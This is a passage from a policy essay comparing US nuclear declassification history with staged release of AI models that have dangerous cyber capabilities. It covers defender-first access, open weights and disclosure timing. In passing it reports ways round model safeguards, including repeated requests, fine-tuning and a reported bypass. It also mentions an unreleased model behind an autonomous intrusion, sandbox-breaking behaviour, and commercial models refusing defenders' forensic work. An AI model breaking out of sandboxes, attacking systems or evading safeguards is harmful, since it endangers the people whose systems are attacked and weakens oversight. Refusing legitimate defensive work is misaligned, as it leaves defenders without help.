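For production, the line between open and secret information depends on detail, so a textbook account is open while an engineer's account of a critical step is not. For tests, it depends on precision. Officials may publish that a test had a yield of 20 to 150 kilotons without giving the exact figure, which is one answer to Manley's question about releasing a rough value and keeping a better one secret. For reactors, it depends on who uses the technology. All basic science is open, and so is anything that concerns only health, safety or the environment.

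Past releases also shaped the boundary. The regulation leaves uranium enrichment out of the open civilian fuel cycle but presumes that most technology for reprocessing spent fuel is open, even though reprocessing yields plutonium. Officials had released that technology in the 1950s and could not legally take it back. Someone drawing the boundary today based only on danger might well put enrichment and reprocessing on the same side.

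The listed status is only a presumption. An official may argue that a new fact in an open area should be secret, or the reverse, but has to start from the list. Words such as "details" and "critical" also leave much to judgement, and reviewers still need their guides to apply them. But an outside scientist can now look up roughly which areas are secret, which was impossible in 1946, when the guides were secret too. Nuclear officials could write such a list partly because weapons, reactors and production plants are fairly distinct subjects, and it is an open question whether AI research has subjects as distinct as these.

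### A second, lower fence

In 1981 Congress created a category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), mainly for facts that might help a terrorist attack a nuclear site, such as building layouts and emergency plans. Police officers and firefighters needed some of this information, but the Department of Energy thought it impractical to give them all security clearances. The new category let officials share the information with them while withholding it from the public.

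Officials soon extended the label to other subjects, including technical data that might help a country make weapons, such as new developments in plutonium extraction, whose basic methods were already public. Department reviewers found that this mostly did little to stop the spread of weapons and sometimes kept people from learning about technology for cleaning up contaminated sites. They estimated that limiting the label to security matters would cut the number of documents carrying it by 80 percent.

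The committee had received no persuasive justification for keeping the category. According to the National Research Council, critics found its criteria hard to distinguish from those for classified information and complained that it made it easy for officials to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Supporters replied that without the category, officials would have to choose between full secrecy and full release, and would sometimes choose secrecy.

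That reply has some merit, since the lighter clearance of the 1950s had shown that a middle tier could get information to people who needed it. But that clearance required a background check, and UCNI offered much weaker protection. The department's reviewers advised officials not to rely on UCNI to keep anything from a determined adversary. They wrote that information should stay classified if national security required it to be secret.

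### A document a minute

Even after an agency defines a narrow secret area, someone must check the files before anything can be released. The largest attempt at a fast review came two decades before the committee's report, so it did not test the committee's advice. But it is the best evidence of what can happen when an agency tries to release most of its old documents quickly.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam. The next month the Atomic Energy Commission started a review to make sure it was not keeping documents secret unnecessarily. By the end of 1978 reviewers had gone through about 2,782,000 documents, mostly from inactive files, and declassified about 1,457,000, or 52 percent.

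The Commission normally required two reviews before it declassified a document, but it required only one for this programme. Most reviewers were technical experts who did not necessarily know the classification rules, and some of them declassified documents outside their fields.

At Los Alamos in January and February 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days and declassified 234,315 of them. Each person handled about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute in an eight-hour day. In the 1957 review of reactor documents, about 80 people worked for a week or two each and averaged between 23 and 47 documents per person per working day. The Los Alamos teams worked at least ten times as fast, although their documents may have been shorter.

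The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1979 that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. According to Quist, about 30 boxes of the documents had gone to the National Archives, where a historian noticed some worrying material and told the laboratory. Officials then checked about two-thirds of those documents and arrived at the 6 percent figure. The boxes were not a random sample, so the rate for all 234,315 declassified documents could have been higher or lower.

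The Department of Energy estimated that between 1 and 3 percent of the releases in the whole programme were mistakes, which would mean that reviewers wrongly released roughly 15,000 to 44,000 documents. Most of these may have been of little use to anyone, but an adversary interested in weapon design needs only a few useful ones. In 1978, a library user without a security clearance found a report on the open shelves at Los Alamos that reportedly contained significant design information.

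A second reviewer would have caught some of the mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one secret in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. In practice they may well miss the same ones. Quist points out that authors often put secrets where they did not belong, such as a passage on weapon design in a report about reactors. Material on a narrow subject in a classification guide can therefore be scattered widely through the files. If both reviewers are reactor specialists, both may fail to recognise the weapon design passage.

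Other errors were clerical, not errors of judgement. After another find in May 1979, staff searched the library's open shelves document by document and discovered 14 reports that were clearly marked as classified but had been shelved in the wrong place.

### Trying to take the papers back

Later in 1979 the department decided that all the documents declassified in the programme should be treated as classified again at their original levels until they were re-examined. It began by re-examining about 36,000 for which it had issued formal declassification notices, and would re-examine the other 1.4 million or so only as necessary.

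The order could protect documents still in government files, but it could do little about copies that had already reached outside readers, and it may have shown those readers which papers deserved a closer look. It also cancelled most of the programme's benefit. By the department's own estimate, at least 97 percent of these documents were harmless, so officials had closed more than a million harmless documents because perhaps 15,000 to 44,000 others had been released in error.

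In December 1993, when O'Leary wanted faster releases, the department again allowed a single new review for these documents, counting the 1970s review as the first. Quist doubts that the earlier review should have counted, given who carried it out.

The committee thought the suggested methods of bulk declassification were too dangerous. Instead, it proposed sorting documents by how likely they were to contain secrets, then giving the least likely ones priority and a lighter check. It also suggested experimenting with artificial intelligence for the sorting. Congress had already funded a programme in 1994 to develop software that could do the first of the two reviews, but in 1997 the department still required two human readers.

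A cheaper remedy is to separate secret material from the rest when writing a document. The department generally classified a whole document at the level of its most secret passage without marking that passage, while most other agencies marked secret portions. The committee and the department's reviewers recommended marking, and Meserve and colleagues suggested putting secret material in an annex that officials could store separately.

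They also described what could happen otherwise, using a lawsuit over the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. People who claimed that radioactive releases from the plant had harmed them sued the government and asked for records of missing nuclear material. The department first estimated that it would have to review 11,000 pages, then raised the estimate to 670,000 within a few months. It increased its reviewing staff from 14 to 28, missed the court's deadline and spent millions of dollars. In the end the plaintiffs agreed that the small amount of information it could release was of little use to them.

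### Page by page

Agencies with little experience of nuclear secrets made the next large error. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the government to declassify historically valuable documents at least 25 years old. The order did not apply to Restricted Data, but many nuclear documents were mixed in with diplomatic and military ones. To move quickly, some agencies declassified hundreds of thousands of pages after reading only a sample. They missed nuclear secrets that were marked incorrectly or not at all, and some that were marked correctly.

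In mid-1998 a group of senators complained of a "frenzied attempt" to meet the deadline. That October Congress required a page-by-page search of these records for nuclear information, unless officials determined that the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any.

The department checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released and found nuclear secrets on 14,890 of them, about 1.6 percent. Later audits of about 184 million publicly available pages at the National Archives found 654 documents containing such secrets. The two results can't be compared directly, because the first counts pages and the second counts documents, and the department may have started with the files it most suspected. Neither figure shows how much harm the releases did. Both include information on the military use of weapons as well as their design, and some of the information on use would have been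 decades old.

The 1998 law protected the narrow area by requiring a search of nearly everything around it. This was a sensible response to agencies that had not checked their records properly, but it made releasing the rest more expensive, the opposite of what the committee had hoped for. Quist concludes that large reviews will always release some secrets by mistake, and that preventing this entirely would usually cost too much.

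### The fence widens again

In 1999 and 2000 two scandals at Los Alamos led to much tighter security. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at the laboratory, of giving nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with doing so, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information. In May 2000, staff discovered that two hard drives with weapons information were missing. The drives reappeared more than a month later in a secure area that investigators had already searched twice.

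The department responded with rules for all its laboratories, including those that did no secret work. John Hamre, who headed a commission the Energy Secretary set up to study the problem, criticised this approach in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). He compared the department's most sensitive work to a few "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. He argued that officials would protect the islands badly if they tried to protect the whole ocean.

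Hamre's argument is stronger on logic than on measurement. His commission visited laboratories and heard about low morale, confused lines of authority and a loss of trust between scientists and security staff, but his article does not estimate how much research the rules prevented. Still, neither scandal involved information that officials had declassified, since the drives and the files in Lee's case were already inside the fence. If the cases revealed a weakness, the fence was too low, and extra rules at an unclassified physics laboratory could not raise it.

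Hamre also found that laboratories had invented their own labels for "sensitive unclassified information", a category he thought had no usable definition. After the attacks of September 2001, such labels spread through the government. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2004 that no statute defined "sensitive but unclassified", and that critics thought officials should classify information if it needed protection. Early in 2002, the Defense Department drafted rules that would have required researchers to get approval before discussing or publishing any unclassified work it had sponsored. It withdrew the draft after universities objected.

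President Reagan's 1985 directive remained in force throughout, as Condoleezza Rice, then the National Security Advisor, confirmed in a letter in November 2001. But Hamre wrote that too few officials knew about the directive or used it. The new caution affected even the Department of Energy's catalogue of declassified facts. Quist reports that the department marked at least one edition after January 2001 "Official Use Only" and withheld it from the public.

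## Could the nuclear tests time the disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities?

An AI developer whose model has a dangerous capability must make at least three decisions: whether to announce the capability, whether to explain how it built the model, and whether to let others use the model on the developer's computers. The nuclear tests can help with the timing of all three, but the best timing usually differs between them.

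### The fact that it works

*Declassifying Classified Information* counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major declassification of American nuclear information, because it revealed that enriched uranium could produce a bomb. The bombing of Nagasaki three days later revealed the same about plutonium. Each explosion removed some of the doubt that Groves and Urey had described to Congress, though neither revealed how to build a bomb.

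AI developers now make this kind of disclosure routinely. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in a coming model, Astra, and said it was disclosing this to be open with the public and security specialists. Developers also publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests of its abilities and risks.

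Anthropic also disclosed a little about the route to this capability, attributing Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. A competitor already trying to improve its model's coding could conclude that it might not need a separate programme for cyberattacks.

Even so, these announcements probably revealed less than Hiroshima did. Before 1945 no country could be sure that a bomb would work, whereas AI developers in 2026 could watch models improve from one release to the next. The announcements were also more useful to defenders, because a software company that hears about such a model can start checking its own code, while a city could do little to prepare for an atomic bomb. This is a good reason to announce a dangerous capability early, even when everything else about it has to stay secret for longer.

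### Methods, results and access

Anthropic did not explain how to train a model like Mythos Preview. It also withheld details of many software flaws the model had found, since anyone who read a full description of one could attack the software. It described some that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description, and promised the details once a fix was in place. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it had the description in April. Physicists in 1940 also needed to prove when they had obtained results they were withholding, and they did so by having journals print delayed papers under their original dates.

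A developer can also publish a model's results without releasing the model. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the arguments but couldn't use the model themselves.

Hosted access gives people more than results, because they choose the questions. It may also let a capability spread through distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have complained about groups doing this without permission. Hosting a model therefore keeps its weights private but does not fully protect its capabilities.

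### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to time disclosures of this kind. OpenAI published a paper on the model in February but released the weights in four steps. A version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) came out the same month, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

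OpenAI's reason was that people might use the larger versions to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news (Shevlane and Dafoe 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). OpenAI called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later.

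Two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own full-size version of GPT-2 in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the original. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

Other teams used computer security to argue for openness. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to generate fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They published the code, gave the larger weights to researchers who emailed them, and released those weights to everyone some months later. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he published his own team's model, he said that such models were dangerous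 and that this was a reason to make them available to researchers.

In November OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is hard to interpret, because OpenAI could have said the same if the model was harmless, if the delay had worked or if nobody had noticed the misuse. The replication is more informative. OpenAI had published enough about its method for two students to produce a substitute in about six months, so withholding the weights could not have delayed others much longer than that. Shevlane and Dafoe add that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a paper, while very few could have had the original insight. On that view, the paper was a more important disclosure than the weights for anyone with the money and skill to use it.

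It was also unclear what defenders were supposed to do during the delay. A software company warned early of a flaw can fix it, but newspapers and shoppers had no comparable way to protect themselves against convincing fake text.

### When does publication help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe tried to work out when publishing dangerous research does more for the people preventing harm than for the people causing it. Their main questions are:

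- Would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves?
- Could they understand it and put it to use?
- How many more people would work on a defence if they knew about the problem?
- Is a good defence possible?
- How difficult and expensive would it be to put the defence in place everywhere?

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each thing a developer might release. A new scientific idea mainly helps groups that are already very capable. Code helps less capable groups, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

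Shevlane and Dafoe's questions overlap with the nuclear tests. The spread test covers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and the military-value test includes whether they could use it. The nuclear lists have no equivalent of the questions about defence. Officials had little reason to ask them because, in Shevlane and Dafoe's example, a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out economic and scientific benefits, so a developer would still need something like the commercial-need test.

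Shevlane and Dafoe also give less weight than nuclear officials did to what rivals have published or might publish. Researchers often argue that publishing will do no harm because somebody else soon will, or because similar work is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore both arguments and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible when a rival is only expected to publish, since two developers who each expect the other to publish may both do so. It seems too strict for work already in print, because a developer that refuses to host its own model protects nobody if anyone can download an equally capable one.

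The answers to almost all of these questions favour disclosing software flaws. Programs have so many flaws that an attacker may well find one independently, programmers can often write a patch (a correction to the code) within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research would be similar, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with its false alarms. The Grover team also found that when they removed the articles their detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder for it to recognise.

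Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases". They were comparing it with computer security, where programmers can fix a flaw once it has been described. Their doubts still seem to apply to models that find software flaws, the dangerous capability that developers were most worried about in 2026, because fixing one flaw doesn't remove a model's ability to find the next.

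Patches may not come quickly. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that the slow part of security was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations warned that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm defenders in the near term. The case for disclosing flaws assumes that fixes will soon follow, so it weakens if a model finds thousands of flaws at once.

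### How developers stage access now

Since April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have both used defender-first access, which means giving a capability to selected defenders before others so that they can prepare. The main steps were:

| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 11 partner organisations and over 40 others that maintain critical software |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
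| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordinary customers could use Fable, which blocked advanced cyber work; selected defenders could use Mythos |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Wide release for defensive tasks; a small group of testers for the strongest cyber functions |
| October | Mythos 5.1 | Applicants whom Anthropic had verified, in three tiers |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Some of the customers in OpenAI's programme for offensive security testing |

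Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally, and that as far as it knew, so did every other developer, but it released Fable a week later. Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and apparently settled for strong ones. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might block some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

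Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a bypass, presumably of the models' safeguards. By August, Anthropic was extending access to Mythos 5 again.

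This time Anthropic offered the model's results to more people than the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argued that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model. A customer who can only submit code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches cannot easily ask for an attack. The customer must still own the code, because a list of flaws in someone else's software would help an attacker nearly as much.

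The three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* work much like the lighter nuclear clearance and the access permits of the 1950s. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to individuals. The middle tier lets up to 75 people per organisation develop attacks for authorised tests, and the highest lets up to 25 people per organisation test systems such as power grids. Applicants for the two higher tiers must supply evidence about their work, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

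OpenAI has generally offered access more widely than Anthropic. In April it was already letting verified users apply for a model with fewer restrictions, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The widely released version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). When OpenAI decides who may have more access, it considers, among other things, how much the applicant could strengthen security for others.

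Both companies relaxed their limits again in November. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected customers and on the same day opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to everyone in that programme, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. The company says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If they are, more than half of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless.

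### The three tests and a model that finds flaws

Suppose a developer has a model that is clearly better at finding flaws than anything an attacker can get, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. The table gives one reasonable set of answers to the three tests.

| Possible disclosure | Do attackers have it already? | Would it help them? | Who needs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can find severe flaws | Partly, because earlier models were improving | A little | Everyone who has to prepare |
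| Details of one unfixed flaw | Possibly, if they have found it themselves | Greatly, until users install a patch | Whoever maintains the software |
| How to train the model | Probably very few do | Greatly, if they can afford the training | Rival developers, but few defenders |
| Access with dangerous requests blocked | No | Little, if the blocks work | Ordinary customers |
| Access without the blocks | No | Greatly | Professional security testers |

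The tests broadly agree that the developer should announce the capability, tell the maintainer about the flaw before telling the public, and keep the training method secret. They conflict on whether to give access to the model without the blocks, because security testers need the functions that would help attackers most.

**Spread.** In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had at least one by November but also restricted access, so an attacker could not simply switch to it. Nuclear officials faced the same situation when several governments knew how to build centrifuges and all kept the details secret. For decisions about access, the useful comparison is between the restricted model and the best substitute an unapproved person can get. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some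 security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Their complaint suggests that some useful capability has spread, though not that open-weight models can match the restricted ones.

**Military value.** A flaw-finding model becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix the flaws it can find. There is some evidence of this from Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who said that each round of work on the Firefox browser with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 severe flaws in Firefox. A new model can therefore be dangerous even to software that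 older models have searched thoroughly.

This suggests releasing the older model more widely after defenders have used a newer one to repair their software. Obsolescence could be a better reason for release here than it was for nuclear technology, because defenders can make the old model less dangerous. However, an old model that finds no new vulnerabilities in Firefox might still find many in hospital software that nobody has updated for years. A developer that tests the model only on well-maintained programs would repeat the mistake that American officials made about calutrons.

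The commercial need is large. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Many defenders can manage with patches and alerts, though, which the developer can provide without giving them the model. It has to consider unrestricted access only for people whose work requires it, such as a firm that a bank has hired to attack the bank's own systems.

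The seller also decides whether an applicant's need is great enough, which creates a conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a nuclear power industry, but it did not earn more by issuing more permits. A developer could reduce the conflict by letting an outside body judge applicants' needs, much as Anthropic shares its top-tier reviews with the government.

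Delaying disclosure has drawbacks that the nuclear tests do not measure well. Restricting a model leaves one company with knowledge of serious flaws in most of the world's software, and it gives spies a stronger reason to steal the weights. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised both objections in April. Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned in 2019 that withholding research could concentrate power in a few wealthy groups. Restricting access also favours the organisations that get it first. Axios reported that some had spent two months lobbying Anthropic.

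### What would trigger the next stage?

A developer could turn the three tests into conditions that it can measure:

- **From a few defenders to many:** maintainers have fixed most of the severe flaws that the first group found, and users have installed the patches.
- **From vetted users to everyone, with blocks:** independent testers have tried for a set period to get past the safeguards and have failed.
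- **From blocked to unblocked access:** a free substitute is about as capable, or the model no longer finds many severe flaws in a broad sample of software.

Suppose that a model found 300 severe flaws in a sample of 1,000 programs last year, defenders then used a newer model to repair those programs, and the old model now finds 3. That is good evidence that the old model has lost most of its value against those programs. The sample would also have to include neglected software, and the developer would have to test the versions that people actually run. The likelihood that defenders will act in time needs a separate estimate. It matters even more when releasing model weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them.

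Some of these figures already exist, but they are difficult to use. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws by June, but a developer cannot tell from that total how many they had fixed. Accounts also differ on how many of the flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber were fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the owners had patched all of them, while Help Net Security wrote only that Mozilla had released fixes for many of those in Firefox.

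Anthropic has published one clear trigger. It will reveal the details of a flaw once a fix is in place. It made general access to Mythos-level capabilities conditional on "highly robust safeguards" but gave no figure for how robust. The Cyber Verification Program's rules are much more specific, but they determine who may join a tier, not when Anthropic will open it to more people. OpenAI's Critical threshold triggers more protection. OpenAI gave only an approximate date for the next stage of GPT-6 Cyber, "over the coming weeks".

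A developer also needs conditions for returning to an earlier stage, an option the law did not give nuclear officials. Anthropic abruptly disabled two models in June on government orders, and a developer could do the same if someone found a way around its safeguards. Customers would still know about any flaws they had already found, but they could not use the model to look for more. Because hosted access is easier to reverse than publication, a developer can reasonably widen access on weaker evidence than an official would need to release a nuclear secret.

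## Could the nuclear tests time the release of model weights?

Model weights are the hardest thing for an AI developer to release at the right time, because nobody can take them back and someone who downloads them can run the model without knowing how it works. By contrast, an engineer who read a declassified report on plutonium still had to design and build a plant.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the control over users that hosting provides. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't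 need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because when the model refused a cyber task, they could repeat the request a few times until it complied.

The usual way to remove safeguards is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe this as cheap and easy, and add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident. They also doubt that licences help much. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used them.

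When the Department of Energy tried to take back nuclear papers in 1979, it could at least lock up the copies in its own files. A developer that deletes its weights from a website achieves less, because every remaining copy is complete and anyone can duplicate it. The weights may also turn out to be more dangerous than they seemed. AISI thought its tests probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tried special techniques to improve their performance, and other people can try those techniques for as long as they like.

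The main practical barrier is hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, needs only one. A small group can also pay a hosting company to run a model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with a leading closed model from Anthropic, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

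### How far behind are the open models?

To apply the spread test to weights, a developer has to check whether people can already download a comparable model. Several organisations estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. They include AISI, the research organisation Epoch AI, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The latest estimate for cyber tasks, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

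| Estimate | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

All the figures for 2026 are between four and seven months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading closed models on cyber tasks than in general, while Epoch's two estimates suggest that open models are further behind on cyber tasks than in general. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's earlier estimate of the gap in general ability was three months, slightly shorter than its current one.

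The result also depends on the task. AISI tested models on 70 short exercises, ranging from problems a data analyst might attempt to ones for experts, and on a set of simulated networks. On the short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

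AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3. It outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not carry out the hardest attacks, according to The Decoder. AISI had also warned that its figures do not predict how soon an open model will match the large improvements of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

A developer that wants to publish could take advantage of this variation by choosing which benchmark to use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on a benchmark for finding known software flaws, whereas Epoch's combined cyber score put it six to seven months behind. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the tasks before anyone sees the scores.

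### A year is too long

The 15-scientist test of 1945, read literally, would keep the weights of every leading model secret, because no college laboratory has the computers to train one. The French company Mistral used 3,800 advanced chips to train its Large 4 model, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*.

But the test was meant to measure how much work a release would save a rival, and a rival in AI can avoid the work by waiting. If someone else publishes a comparable model within four to seven months, 15 scientists, or one person with no scientific training, will have the capability in less than a year without discovering anything. If waiting counts, almost any leading model would pass the one-year test on the day its developer finished it. This was less true in 2024, when Epoch estimated that open models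 were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task (cited in Özcan et al.).

One response is to shorten the one-year period. A year was roughly a third of the time the Manhattan Project took, and a third of a four-to-seven-month lead is about six to ten weeks. Under a six-week test, a developer with a five-month lead would withhold its weights for about three and a half months, until a free equivalent was six weeks away. The developer would have to forecast other developers' releases, though, and a third is an arbitrary fraction.

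A better test may be whether a delay gives defenders enough time to prepare. The 1945 test measured only the rival's effort. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix their software before the same capability becomes freely available. By this test, a six-week delay is long enough if defenders need a month but far too short if they need a year.

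### Who is delayed?

Commey's preprint is an attempt to model this mathematically. It compares four things a developer could do with a dangerous model:

- keep it under controlled access, either hosted or limited to approved users;
- give it to selected defenders for a period, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights immediately, with safeguards that skilled users can remove;
- publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

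Commey considers how each policy affects three groups. If the developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer programmers who may have no other way to get a comparable model.

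Withholding the model can delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. In Commey's baseline example, a sophisticated adversary takes just over a year on average to find a substitute, and a defender takes about 17 months. After one year, the adversary has a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute, and the defender has a 50 percent chance. Immediate publication would have given both of them the model from the start, so it would have raised the adversary's chance of having the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50.

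This does not settle whether to publish. An opportunistic attacker with almost no chance of finding a substitute gains nearly the full 100 points from publication. The comparison also reverses if defenders already have good alternatives. In another of Commey's examples, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary's capability as to the defender's.

The nuclear spread test usually treated outsiders as one group, or at most distinguished countries by technical ability. Commey's version requires a separate answer for each group, including the people the developer wants to help.

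An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can delay a defender. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models as the main source of the attack.

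Commey cautions that nobody measured how often commercial models refuse such work or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. The incident shows that a defender needed an open-weight model, but not that it needed the newest one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the wider disagreement. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

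### The chance of a head start

A period of defender-first access creates a real head start only if the defenders finish their work before an adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes. Receiving the model early is not enough. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they succeed:

P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

Here m is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, s is the rate at which the adversary finds a substitute, and t is the number of years before publication. A rate of 2.5 a year means an average wait of 1/2.5 years, or about five months. The first part of the formula is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversary if there is no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before publication.

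The table applies the formula to two adversaries. The slower one is Commey's baseline, with s = 0.95. The faster one is hypothetical, with s = 3, which means it takes an average of four months to find a substitute.

| Time before publication | Defenders' rate (m) | Slower adversary (s = 0.95) | Faster adversary (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
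| 1 year | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 6 months | 5 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

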